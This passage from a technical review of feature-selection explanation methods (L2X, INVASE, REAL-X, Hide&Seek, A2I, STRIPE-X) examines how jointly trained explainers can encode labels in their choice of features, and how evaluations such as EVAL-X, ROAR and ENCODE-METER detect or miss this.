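For every training example, a separate fair coin flip for each feature decides whether the mask $r$ shows it, and $m(x,r)$ is the input with the other features hidden. These masks don't depend on the input, so they contain no information about the output, and the evaluator can't learn a code that links masks to outputs.

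With $d$ features, all $2^d$ masks are equally likely, so the objective averages $2^d$ terms, one for each subset. Each term is largest when $q$ equals the value-only prediction for that subset. A perfect evaluator therefore learns the value-only prediction for every subset. In the three-bit example, it would give the figures in the table's last column. After training, the evaluator receives the features that an explainer selected, and its accuracy on them is the score.

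ROAR also trains a new model, but it uses the explanations to choose which features to remove from the training data, so the new model can learn any code the explanations contain.

Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on artificial data with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. They scored four explainers by AUROC on three data sets. EVAL-X gave lower scores than the separate models, by at most 0.005 on two data sets and 0.027 on the third. On the third it also reversed the order of the two lowest-scoring methods, L2X and INVASE, so small differences between EVAL-X scores don't mean much.

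This check isn't possible with 784 pixels. Random masks leave about 392 of them visible, and a mask with only one visible pixel almost never occurs in training. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that predictors trained on such masks do worse when given very few features. EVAL-X may therefore underrate short explanations even when the selection doesn't encode the answer.

### What L2X and INVASE selected

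Jethani and colleagues trained L2X and INVASE to explain the labels of all ten MNIST digits. As a control, they added BASE-X, a jointly trained method optimised in the same way as their own fix, REAL-X. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a model given the whole image, which classified 97.8% of test images correctly. For L2X, this setting selected one pixel.

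| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, 1 pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

Under EVAL-X, L2X scores the same as a model that answers "1" for every image, since 1 is the most common digit in the test set. Some of the drop may occur because EVAL-X was trained on few single-pixel inputs. But the 96.0% accuracy shows a serious problem even without EVAL-X. A black-or-white pixel's value carries at most 1 bit, and telling ten digits apart takes about 3.3 bits, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position.

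The other two methods scored lower for different reasons. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7, so a nearly empty image could identify the digit. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation with so many features. Its drop to 50.3% is therefore weaker evidence that its selections encode the digit. REAL-X reached 86.7%, so EVAL-X does not give every sparse selection a low score.

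The rule for choosing settings also matters because it picks the shortest selection that still predicts well, and a code makes very short selections possible. Setting $k$ to 50 pixels might give a less extreme result. Still, the rule is natural for users who want short explanations, and it led to a useless explanation with an excellent accuracy score.

The artificial data sets allow a more direct test, because the relevant features are known. Jethani and colleagues used the three data sets from Yoon's tests in which the sign of feature 11 switches between two rules. Feature 11 matters for every input, so a correct explainer would always select it. The jointly trained methods selected it for a minority of inputs in all but one case:

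| The two rules | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR or orange skin | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| XOR or additive | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| Orange skin or additive | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

The second proof implies that the best jointly trained pair should never select feature 11. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's selections of it to incomplete training, and L2X's to having to select more features than it needed. L2X did select feature 11 most often on the only data set where it used $k=5$, which is enough for feature 11 and all four features of either rule.

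The problem would have been hard to see from accuracy alone. On the first data set, INVASE's accuracy fell from 71.3% with its own predictor to 66.8% under EVAL-X. L2X's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points on each of the three data sets, and rose on two of them.

Ellinson and colleagues repeated this kind of test 20 times on each data set. INVASE selected feature 11 for about 51% of inputs, close to the 50% that they proved a code can reach, and L2X selected it for about 58%. INVASE's result is the more convincing sign of a code, because almost all the relevant features it missed were feature 11, the one that the mask could replace. It found between 83% and 90% of all relevant features, and counting feature 11 as always found would raise this to at least 99.8%. L2X found only 44% to 53% of the relevant features and missed feature 11 no more often than the rest, so it may simply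 have learned poorly in that experiment.

INVASE also varied greatly between runs. In single runs with different degrees of correlation between the features, the share of inputs for which it selected feature 11 ranged from 6% to 84%. A user who trains an explainer once can't know in advance how much its selections will encode the answer.

### What the original model's predictions show

The main results for L2X on real data don't depend on its jointly trained predictor. Chen and colleagues measured post-hoc accuracy with the original black-box model. That model never trained with the explainer, so it could not have learned that a comma or a certain position stood for "positive".

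The predictor for film reviews ignores word positions, so it could not have used most of the 64 bits either. The explainer could still have signalled the label through its choice of words, as in the example of the comma and the full stop, but not by hiding one half of a review.

Later experiments confirm that post-hoc accuracy can reveal when the selection encodes the class. Bai and colleagues gave L2X's explainer the black-box model's output as an additional input, so it no longer had to infer the class. Post-hoc accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.2% to 48.8%, about chance level. The explainer now tended to select common words like "and", or rare words that the model represents with a single "unknown" symbol. On two image data sets, however, the same change raised post-hoc accuracy.

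Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed the safeguard against codes from their own method, whose explainer also receives the model's output. A new network trained on the selected words reproduced the film-review classifier's label 99.3% of the time, but the classifier itself, given the same words, did so only 78.3% of the time. When the classifier received only the unselected words, its label stayed the same for 97.6% of reviews. The new network could learn the code, but most of the evidence for the classifier's label was in the words left out.

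The high post-hoc accuracies reported in 2018 therefore count against L2X's selections being pure codes, but they don't rule out a partial code. If three of the ten words are enough for the classifier to keep its label, the other seven could serve only to signal that label to the predictor.

The test can also miss the omission of a control-flow feature, which determines the branch a model follows. Suppose a model for patients with chest pain receives a zero in place of the troponin level and treats it as a normal result. For every patient whose troponin was normal, the model still follows the right branch and keeps its prediction, even though the explanation omits the troponin level that determined the branch.

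The objection is most serious for results that rely on a network trained on the explainer's selections. Bang and colleagues compared VIBI with L2X by measuring how often the jointly trained predictor reproduced the black-box model's label, and an explainer can raise that figure by encoding the label in its choice of features. The same doubt applies to Yoon's finding that INVASE's selections predicted deaths from heart failure as well as all 31 features did. A network trained on masked records can also learn from the masks, so the result does not prove that the discarded features were unnecessary.

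LIME and Kernel SHAP are not affected, because they have no explainer that could pass information to a jointly trained predictor. Chen and colleagues' theorem still holds, since it defines the best subset by the prediction made from feature values alone. The error arises when a predictor that learns from the explainer's own masks replaces that prediction.

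## Repairs that stop the predictor from reading the selection

An explainer can encode the answer in its choice of features only if the predictor learns to decode that choice. Researchers have tried to prevent this by penalising such encoding, by training the predictor on masks the explainer did not choose, and by disguising which features are hidden.

### An adversary that predicts from the hidden features

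Liang and colleagues added a third network, the adversary, which predicts the black-box model's output from the features that the explainer leaves out. With $\bar S$ for these hidden features, the objective is

$$\max\; I(X_S;Y)-I(X_{\bar S};Y).$$

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the predictor and the adversary each learn to predict the output from their own part of the input. In the second, both stay fixed while the explainer changes its selections to help the predictor and hinder the adversary. Liang and colleagues call this adversarial infidelity learning, because the explainer learns to make the adversary's predictions unfaithful to the model.

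The adversary receives the features the explainer leaves out, so it can also read a code in the selection. If the explainer hides a different half of the review for each class, the adversary can tell the class from which half it receives, just as the predictor can. The code helps both equally, so the explainer gains nothing from using it. Liang and colleagues argue more generally that their objective encourages the mask to be independent of the output.

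Independence of the mask and the output doesn't rule out every code, as the three-bit example shows. There the output follows $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$, with probability 0.9. The table gives the information, in bits, that each network can obtain about the output:

| What the explainer shows | Predictor | Adversary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ if the likely output is 1, $b$ if it is 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
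| The bit that matters | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| The bit that matters, and $c$ | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

The objective rejects the explainer in the first row, whose mask reveals the likely output. But it gives the other two the same score, so it doesn't penalise the omission of $c$. If $c=1$ and the explainer shows $a$, the adversary receives $b$ and $c$, neither of which carries information about an output that follows $a$. The predictor can still infer $c$ from the mask. The mask depends only on $c$, which is independent of the output, so the mask already has the independence that the objective encourages.

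The adversary made a large difference on film reviews. Given ten selected words, the classifier gave the same label as it did for the full review in 98.5% of cases, up from 78.3% without the adversary (L2X reached 89.2%). Given only the unselected words, it did so in 59.1% of cases, down from 97.6% without the adversary. Twenty Tencent employees guessed the sentiment of 500 reviews from the selected words. They matched the classifier's label 93.0% of the time, compared with 83.5% for L2X's words.

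Part of the improvement came from giving the explainer the classifier's output as an extra input. Without this input, the classifier kept its label for 92.5% of reviews. An explainer that receives the output can select words that support the label, whether or not the classifier depended on them.

The 59.1% figure also overstates how badly the adversary did. A new network trained on the unselected words still recovered the classifier's label for 81.8% of reviews, because removing ten words seldom removes all the evidence from a long review. On the digits 3 and 8, Liang and colleagues gave the adversary's loss a weight of only 0.001, and a new network recovered the label from the unselected pixels 99.7% of the time.

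### A predictor trained only on random subsets

REAL-X, the method of Jethani and colleagues, removes the predictor's opportunity to learn a code. It trains the predictor $q$ on random masks, exactly as EVAL-X trains its evaluator. The explainer draws its own masks $z$ and learns from the predictor's response to the masked input $m(x,z)$, with a price $\lambda$ for each selected feature:

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{E}(x)}\bigl[\log q(y\mid m(x,z))-\lambda|z|\bigr].$$

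The predictor never trains on the explainer's masks, so it can't adapt to them. Jethani and colleagues got similar results whether they trained both networks at the same time or the predictor first. They estimated the explainer's gradient with REBAR, a version of the score-function estimator. REBAR draws hard yes-or-no masks and uses related soft masks only to reduce the gradient's noise, without changing its average.

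In the three-bit example, a perfectly trained REAL-X predictor that receives only $a$ can't infer $c$ from the mask. Showing $c$ as well therefore shortens the code by 0.168 bits, and the explainer selects $c$ whenever $\lambda$ is below that. With joint training, selecting $c$ doesn't improve the objective for any positive $\lambda$. REAL-X credits control-flow features for what their values contribute, but a large enough $\lambda$ still removes them from the explanation.

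Jethani and colleagues tested this on the three artificial data sets in which feature 11 decides which of two rules applies. REAL-X selected feature 11 for every input. The table compares it with BASE-X, the jointly trained control:

| The two rules | REAL-X: relevant features found | REAL-X: selections wrong | BASE-X: relevant features found | BASE-X: selections wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR or orange skin | 98.4% | 10.7% | 84.7% | 1.3% |
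| XOR or additive | 96.7% | 6.3% | 75.6% | 1.6% |
| Orange skin or additive | 93.5% | 2.6% | 83.5% | 1.1% |

REAL-X found more of the relevant features but also selected more irrelevant ones. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that its predictor work with random selections.

On handwritten digits, REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, where they scored far higher than those of any jointly trained method. EVAL-X somewhat favours REAL-X, because it scores selections with a network trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor. The explainer still adapts to its predictor, even though random masks prevent the reverse, and the seven-point gap between the two accuracies suggests that it exploited that predictor's quirks.

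#### The chest X-ray study

Jethani and colleagues also used 5,600 chest X-rays, of which 2,776 showed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Radiologists diagnose it by comparing the greatest widths of the heart and chest and examining the heart's outline. A useful selection should therefore include the edges of the heart and of the chest cavity.

The methods selected square blocks of each image, and a network given the whole image reached 78.0% accuracy. L2X's predictor reached 75.0% from ten blocks, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% from the same selections. BASE-X's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 51.7% under EVAL-X, and INVASE's was 52.3%. With 300 test images, these three EVAL-X scores are practically no better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did best under EVAL-X.

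Two radiologists then compared the selections for 50 test images. The methods appeared in random order, and the radiologists ranked them, with ties allowed, by whether the visible blocks provided enough information for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

This is strong evidence that REAL-X's selections were more useful to doctors. It is weaker evidence about whether a network relied on the same blocks, because the radiologists judged the selections by how people diagnose the condition. The question also favours methods that show more of the image.

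#### One predictor for every subset

REAL-X's single predictor has a harder task than a jointly trained one, because it has to handle every possible subset of features rather than only the subsets its explainer selects. When Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X, a single network did slightly worse than a separate network for each subset, even with 11 features. The number of subsets doubles with every additional feature, and very small subsets are rare among random masks, so REAL-X can do badly when an explanation is limited to a few features.

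### Attacking the predictor with misleading words

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* keeps joint training and looks for codes as they form. It applies to text classifiers like those Lei and colleagues introduced. These classifiers learn from true labels, so the method explains the data rather than an existing model.

The paper begins with an experiment on reviews of beer aroma. The experimenters trained an explainer to select about 10% of each text, with no reward for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these arbitrary selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a classifier trained on full texts. The full-text classifier was only about 58% accurate on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence of sentiment.

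The paper concludes that selection can link a word to the label even if the two are unrelated in the original data. A full stop occurs in both positive and negative reviews, but if the explainer happens to select it more often from positive ones, the predictor learns to treat it as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the explainer for continuing to select it from those reviews. The experiment's 95% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the predictor did much worse on new reviews, and a network that had only memorised its training texts would show the same pattern.

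The proposed repair, called A2I, adds an attacker, which selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as praise, the attacker can select one from any negative review. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will seldom find any there. For two classes, the attacker $f_a$ and the predictor $f_p$ minimise

$$\text{attacker: } \mathrm{CE}\bigl(1-Y,\;f_p(f_a(X))\bigr),\qquad \text{predictor: } \mathrm{CE}\bigl(Y,\;f_p(f_g(X))\bigr)+\mathrm{CE}\bigl((\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\;f_p(f_a(X))\bigr).$$

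The explainer $f_g$ and the predictor $f_p$ are trained together on the ordinary loss $\mathrm{CE}(Y,f_p(f_g(X)))$. An extra term in the predictor's loss trains it to assign equal probability to every class when given the attacker's selection.

A negative review can contain real praise, and the attacker will select that too. The paper calculates how much harm this does. Suppose some praise occurs in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and a share $P_2$ of negative ones, the explainer selects it from the positive reviews and the attacker from the negative ones. With equally many reviews of each kind, the predictor's loss is smallest when it gives the praise a probability of being positive of

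$$\frac{P_1+\tfrac12P_2}{P_1+P_2}.$$

This probability is at least 0.75 if the praise is no rarer in positive reviews than in negative ones, so the predictor still classifies the review correctly. But the full stop occurs in practically every review, so $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both about 1 and the same formula gives 0.75. By this calculation, A2I reduces the benefit of the code but doesn't remove it. Praise that occurs in every positive review and in 20% of negative ones gets a probability of 0.92. For a positive review, the predictor's loss is then 0.126 bits with the praise and 0.415 bits with the full stop. Without the attacker, both losses could reach zero, and selecting the praise would give the explainer no advantage.

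The repair worked better than this calculation suggests. Without the extra term, the attacker could reverse the predictor's label for most beer reviews. Adding the term reduced the success rate to around 50%, about what it would be if the predictor labelled the attacker's selections at random.

The main results measure agreement with words that annotators had marked. The F1 score combines the share of selected words that annotators marked with the share of marked words that the explainer selected. With about 10% of the text selected, A2I changed the scores of Lei and colleagues' method as follows:

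| Aspect | Original method | With A2I |
|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer: aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The beer scores also rose when the explainer selected 20% or 30% of the text, though in one case by only 0.9 points. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so the consistent improvement is more convincing than any one difference. A2I also raised the scores of FR, a newer method in which the explainer and predictor share part of their network, but usually by less.

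An attack can in principle expose a missing control-flow feature, which Liang and colleagues' adversary can't do. For the three-bit input $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$, the likely output is 1. If the predictor treats any bit it receives as the one that matters, the attacker can change the prediction to 0 by showing only $b=0$. The predictor then has to become less confident whenever it receives $b=0$ alone, including when $b$ does matter. If the explainer also shows $c$, the predictor can distinguish the two cases and stay confident. The paper's experiments on texts and graphs did not test this.

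### Replacing hidden features with random values

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, replaces hidden features with realistic values instead of blanks. In their example of a café whose profits depend on the weather, a jointly trained predictor can treat a blank temperature as "warm". If the predictor receives a temperature drawn at random from the café's records, it can't easily detect that the explainer has hidden the real one. Hiding the temperature then makes predictions worse, so training pushes the explainer to show it.

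The replacement can also be partial. The explainer gives each feature a mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat x_j,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is a random draw from the values of feature $j$ in the training data. If the temperature is 25°C, the draw is 10°C and the mask value is 0.9, the predictor receives 23.5°C. The mixture changes smoothly with the mask, so ordinary gradients can train both networks together, without sampling a subset. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

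The loss is the cross-entropy plus $\lambda_t/d$ times the sum of the mask values. The penalty's weight grows during training:

$$\lambda_t=\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2\lambda_{\max},$$

where $t$ is the current pass through the data and $T$ is the total number of passes. Halfway through, the weight is a quarter of its final value. The networks can therefore learn to predict well before the penalty forces them to drop features. Averaged over six artificial data sets, Hide&Seek found 97.7% of the relevant features with this schedule. With a weight that grew in a straight line it found only 78.4%. Exponents from 3 to 5 found slightly more than the square did, but selected more irrelevant features.

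#### How far the guarantee reaches

Ellinson and colleagues argue that encoding is impossible in the ideal case where every mask value is 0 or 1 and the replacements come from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. The predictor's input would then have the same distribution as real data, so the predictor couldn't distinguish replaced features from original ones.

Hide&Seek meets neither condition. Partial mixing leaves a trace, because averaging two independent values reduces their spread. If a feature has variance $\sigma^2$, a fixed mask value $m$ gives

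$$\mathrm{Var}(z)=\bigl(m^2+(1-m)^2\bigr)\sigma^2.$$

At $m=0.5$, the mixed value has half the variance of the original. For a normally distributed feature, the share of values more than two original standard deviations from the average falls from 4.6% to 0.5%. An extreme value therefore suggests that the explainer either showed or replaced the feature almost fully. Partial mixing also leaks information from features that count as unselected. At $m=0.45$, the mixed value still has a correlation of 0.63 with the original.

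Hide&Seek draws each feature separately, so its draws aren't conditional either. In a table of people's heights and weights, it could give a very tall person the weight of a small child, and a predictor could learn to recognise such combinations. Ellinson and colleagues reply that this is much harder to learn than the meaning of a blank, because the predictor would first have to learn how all the features normally go together.

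Even the ideal conditions don't exclude every code, because the explainer chooses what to hide after seeing the values. Suppose the output equals a fair bit $a$, and $b$ is an unrelated fair bit. The explainer always hides $a$, and shows $b$ only when it equals $a$. When $b$ is hidden, its random replacement equals $a$ half the time. The value that the predictor receives for $b$ therefore matches the output in 75% of cases, yet the predictor's input still has the same distribution as two fair, independent bits.

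This code is inefficient, since showing $a$ would give a perfect prediction. Such codes become worthwhile when an honest explanation needs many features. Suppose the output indicates whether an even number of ten fair bits are 1. An honest explanation has to show all ten. An explainer could instead take nine of the bits and show each one only when it equals the output. It would show 4.5 bits on average, and a majority vote over the nine received values would be right 95% of the time.

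Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with knockoffs, synthetic copies of features that preserve the correlations between them. Swapping features for their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged only if the choice of features doesn't depend on the data, but the explainer uses the data to choose them. In their tests, knockoffs also worked no better than separate random draws. The support for Hide&Seek therefore comes from its experiments rather than from the guarantee.

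#### Results on six artificial data sets

Ellinson and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 examples with 11 independent features. Syn1 to Syn3 use a single rule, and Syn4 to Syn6 switch between two rules according to feature 11. Each cell gives the percentage of relevant features found, then the percentage of selected features that were wrong, as medians of 20 runs:

| Data set | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | L2X |
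|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1: XOR | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 30 / 70 |
| Syn2: orange skin | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 75 / 25 |
| Syn3: additive | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 43 / 57 |
| Syn4: XOR or orange skin | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 44 / 65 |
| Syn5: XOR or additive | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 53 / 57 |
| Syn6: orange skin or additive | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 53 / 47 |

On Syn4 to Syn6, Hide&Seek and REAL-X selected feature 11 for 100% of inputs in the median run, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. When Ellinson and colleagues introduced correlations of up to 0.9 between the features, Hide&Seek still selected feature 11 for at least 99.4% of inputs. This figure should have fallen if Hide&Seek's predictor had learned to recognise unusual combinations of values.

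Training on 10,000 examples and explaining another 10,000 took 3 seconds with L2X, 5 seconds with Hide&Seek, 76 seconds with REAL-X and 79 minutes with INVASE. These times don't isolate the effect of each method's design, because network size and training length also differed. INVASE's networks had about 100,000 parameters and made 10,000 passes through the data, compared with about 3,000 parameters and 500 passes for Hide&Seek.

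### Why L2X's scores differ between 2021 and 2026

L2X found 79% to 81% of the relevant features when Jethani and colleagues tested it on the data sets that switch between rules. It found only 44% to 53% when Ellinson and colleagues tested it with the same functions and number of training examples.

The number of selected features doesn't explain the difference. Jethani and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 7 and kept the most accurate, which were 4, 4 and 5. Ellinson and colleagues used $k=5$ in their main comparison, a setting that should have found at least as many relevant features. With $k=4$, their L2X found even fewer of them (36% on Syn4 and 45% on Syn5).

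Insufficient training is a better explanation. An explainer that picks $k$ of the 11 features at random finds $k/11$ of the relevant ones on average, which is 27%, 36% and 45% for $k=3$, 4 and 5. L2X found 27%, 36% and 44% on Syn4, so it had apparently learned nothing useful about this data set. Jethani and colleagues trained a larger explainer for 1,000 passes through the data, whereas Ellinson and colleagues ran the original L2X code, which finished in three seconds. When they used a million training examples, L2X found 83%, 90% and 91% of the relevant features on Syn4 to Syn6. More examples also mean more training steps per pass, so this test alone can't show whether the extra data or the extra training helped. But L2X had already reached about 80% in 2021 with 10,000 examples, which suggests that it was the training.

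L2X's results in the table above are therefore weak evidence about its objective. With a million examples, L2X selected features perfectly on Syn1 and Syn2 and found slightly more relevant features than INVASE on Syn5 and Syn6, although it still selected more irrelevant ones.

### Where INVASE did better than Hide&Seek

Hide&Seek's lead was less consistent on harder data. Ellinson and colleagues took records of 30,000 credit-card customers, whose bills and payments correlate strongly from month to month. They replaced the real outcomes with labels generated by the six artificial rules, with the customer's age in the role of feature 11. The scores are F1 scores for finding the relevant features, as medians of 20 runs:

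| Rule | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

On Syn2, INVASE identified the relevant features perfectly, while Hide&Seek missed a third of them and 26% of its selections were wrong. Syn2 has no control-flow feature, so INVASE had none to encode. Separate random draws may also have hurt Hide&Seek, because they break the strong links between one month's bill and the next. On the three rules that switch, Hide&Seek did best, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant.

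Adding 89 irrelevant features to the original artificial data also produced mixed results. On Syn1, Hide&Seek had an F1 score of 90 and INVASE scored 0, but on Syn6 INVASE scored 84 and Hide&Seek 70. INVASE scored 0 because its penalty per selected feature was badly chosen. With half that penalty it scored 100 on Syn1, but tuning for predictive accuracy had favored the higher penalty. Users with real data face the same difficulty, because they have no list of relevant features to check the setting against.

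## Defining and measuring encoding

When no list of relevant features is available, a test for encoding can use only the explanations and the data. Puli and colleagues defined encoding statistically and derived such a test from their definition.

For a subset of features $S$, let $E_S$ equal 1 if the explainer selects exactly that subset and 0 if it selects any other. The explainer encodes if

$$Y \not\perp E_S \mid x_S=a$$

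for selections $S$ and values $a$ that together have nonzero probability. The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". In other words, even for someone who already knows the values of the selected features, learning that the explainer selected them changes the probability of the output.

In the three-bit example, $c$ determines whether the output follows $a$ or $b$. An explainer that selects whichever bit the output follows is encoding because, when $a=1$, learning that it selected $a$ raises the probability of an output of 1 from 0.7 to 0.9, and learning that it selected $b$ lowers that probability to 0.5.

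Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. The values must leave some doubt about whether the explainer selected these features, and the selection must change the prediction. An explainer that shows $c$ together with the bit that matters fails the first condition, because $c$ determines which bit it selects. An explainer that chooses between $a$ and $b$ according to an irrelevant fourth bit fails the second, because its choice is unrelated to the output.

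### Three forms of encoding

An explainer can encode by position, using features whose values are irrelevant. For example, it could show one particular background pixel for all photos of dogs and another for all photos of cats.

Encoding by prediction is harder to notice because the selected values look like real evidence. The explainer first works out the prediction from the whole input and then selects the feature that best supports it. If a classifier labels a film review positive because of its last paragraph, the explainer might select the word "charming" from a sentence about the costumes.

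The explainer can also hide a control-flow feature. Puli and colleagues give the example of an image with a coloured patch and two animal photos. The label depends on the upper animal if the patch is blue and on the lower one if it is red. The explainer uses the colour to choose which animal to show but never shows the colour.

Attention weights can fail to reveal a control-flow feature in the same way. Puli and colleagues constructed an attention model that predicts as well as possible and gives its highest weight to whichever of two features matters. The control-flow feature, which determines which of the two matters, never gets the highest weight, so an explanation that shows only the top feature encodes.

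### What a non-encoding explanation guarantees

If an explainer does not encode, its explanations support the same prediction as their values alone:

$$P(Y\mid x_S,\,E_S=1)=P(Y\mid x_S).$$

Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". They conclude that a non-encoding explanation shows every informative input that the explainer used to make the selection. If a hidden feature influenced the selection and thereby revealed something about the output, the equation would not hold.

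This conclusion depends on what counts as informative. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when two fair bits differ, and an explainer uses the first bit to choose which of two irrelevant features to show. The explanation hides the first bit, which affects both the output and the selection. The explainer still doesn't encode, because the first bit alone carries no information about the output.

A non-encoding explanation can also be poor. An explainer that always shows $a$ never encodes, because its selection is the same for every input, but it omits the bit that matters whenever the output follows $b$.

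### Why existing scores miss encoding

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector of encoding if no encoding explanation can reach the best possible value, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. Weak detection has limited practical use because an explanation that scores below the best value may be encoding or may only leave out something useful.

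ROAR, which favours explanations whose removal makes a retrained model less accurate, is not even a weak detector. In the three-bit example, it gives a perfect score to the explainer that shows the bit that matters and hides $c$. Like Liang and colleagues' adversary, ROAR misses the omission because it predicts from the features that the explainer leaves out.

ROAR has a separate weakness with images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) blurred pixel importance scores before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. When the scores are blurred, the removed pixels form compact patches, which destroys more of the picture. On photos of birds, the retrained model was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate when a random rectangle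 covering half of the image was removed.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a text classification method that trains its networks separately. A first model learns from full texts, and any scoring method, such as attention or gradients, then rates how important each word was to that model. An extractor turns these ratings into a short selection of words, and a new classifier learns to predict from the selection. Jain and colleagues call the selections faithful by construction because the new classifier never receives any other words.

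The extractor's ratings, however, come from a model that reads the whole text, so the selection can still encode. In the three-bit example, a new classifier that receives only the relevant bit's value can predict as well as any model could, although $c$ is hidden. Puli and colleagues instead treat FRESH as a score for how badly the remaining text predicts the label after the selected words are deleted, and they find that the encoding explainer also gets a perfect score on this version.

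EVAL-X, whose evaluator trains on random masks, is a weak detector when the score is the average log-probability of the correct output. This score falls short of its maximum by the average KL divergence between the full prediction and the value-only prediction. If an explanation reaches the maximum, the two predictions are equal for every input. All inputs with the same selection and the same selected values then have the same full prediction, so learning that the explainer made this selection does not change the value-only prediction.

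Accuracy can miss encoding entirely. When the evaluator receives only the bit that matters, it gives the likelier output a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, but it still guesses that output. It is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as a model that receives all three bits. In simulations, Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explainers matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC, the measures that Jethani and colleagues had used with EVAL-X.

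Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, had already shown that it is easy to score well on these measures. They had a classifier label film reviews, then selected the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. They used no other information about the classifier. The classifier was 92.5% accurate, while EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten selected words and 92.4% with 100. Neither drop reached the 10% that Hsia and colleagues counted as a sign of encoding. The selected words were real evidence of sentiment, so EVAL-X was right to use them, but its accuracy can't show whether the classifier relied on them.

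EVAL-X is not a strong detector even with log-probabilities, because under a tight limit on the number of features, an encoding explainer can score highest. If an explainer may show only one of the three bits, it scores highest by showing whichever bit matters for the given input, and this explanation is encoding. Always showing $a$ or always showing $c$ scores lower, although neither encodes.

### Adding a penalty for encoding

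The definition leads directly to a measure. If encoding means that the output and the selection depend on each other once the values are known, then conditional mutual information shows how strong this dependence is. Puli and colleagues call the measure ENCODE-METER:

$$\phi(\mathcal{E})=\mathbb{E}_{(S,a)}\bigl[I(E_S;Y\mid x_S=a)\bigr].$$

The average is over the selections and values that the explainer produces. ENCODE-METER is zero exactly when the explainer does not encode.

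For the explainer that shows the bit that matters, given $a=1$ but not the selection, the output has a 70–30 distribution and an entropy of 0.611 nats. Half the time the explainer selects $a$, which leaves a 90–10 distribution (0.325 nats), and half the time it selects $b$, which leaves even odds (0.693 nats). The average is 0.509 nats, so the selection provides 0.102 nats of information about the output. The other selections and values give the same result by symmetry.

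STRIPE-X subtracts this measure from the EVAL-X score, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\phi(\mathcal{E}).$$

Puli and colleagues used $\alpha=20$ in all their experiments. With that weight, exact calculation for the three-bit example gives these scores in nats, where higher is better:

| What the explainer shows | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
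| The bit that matters, and $c$ | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always $a$ | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always $c$ | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| The bit that matters | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| $a$ or $b$, whichever equals the likely output ($a$ if both do) | −0.441 | 0.224 | −4.91 |
| $a$ if the likely output is 1, $b$ if it is 0 | −0.611 | 0.286 | −6.33 |

The dividing line is the negative entropy of the label, $-H(Y)$, which is −0.693 nats when two labels are equally common. A non-encoding explainer has no penalty, and knowing the selected values can't on average make predictions worse than guessing from the label frequencies. Its score is therefore at least $-H(Y)$. An encoding explainer's EVAL-X score is at most $-H(Y\mid X)$, so its STRIPE-X score is below $-H(Y)$ whenever

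$$\alpha\,\phi(\mathcal{E})>H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=I(X;Y).$$

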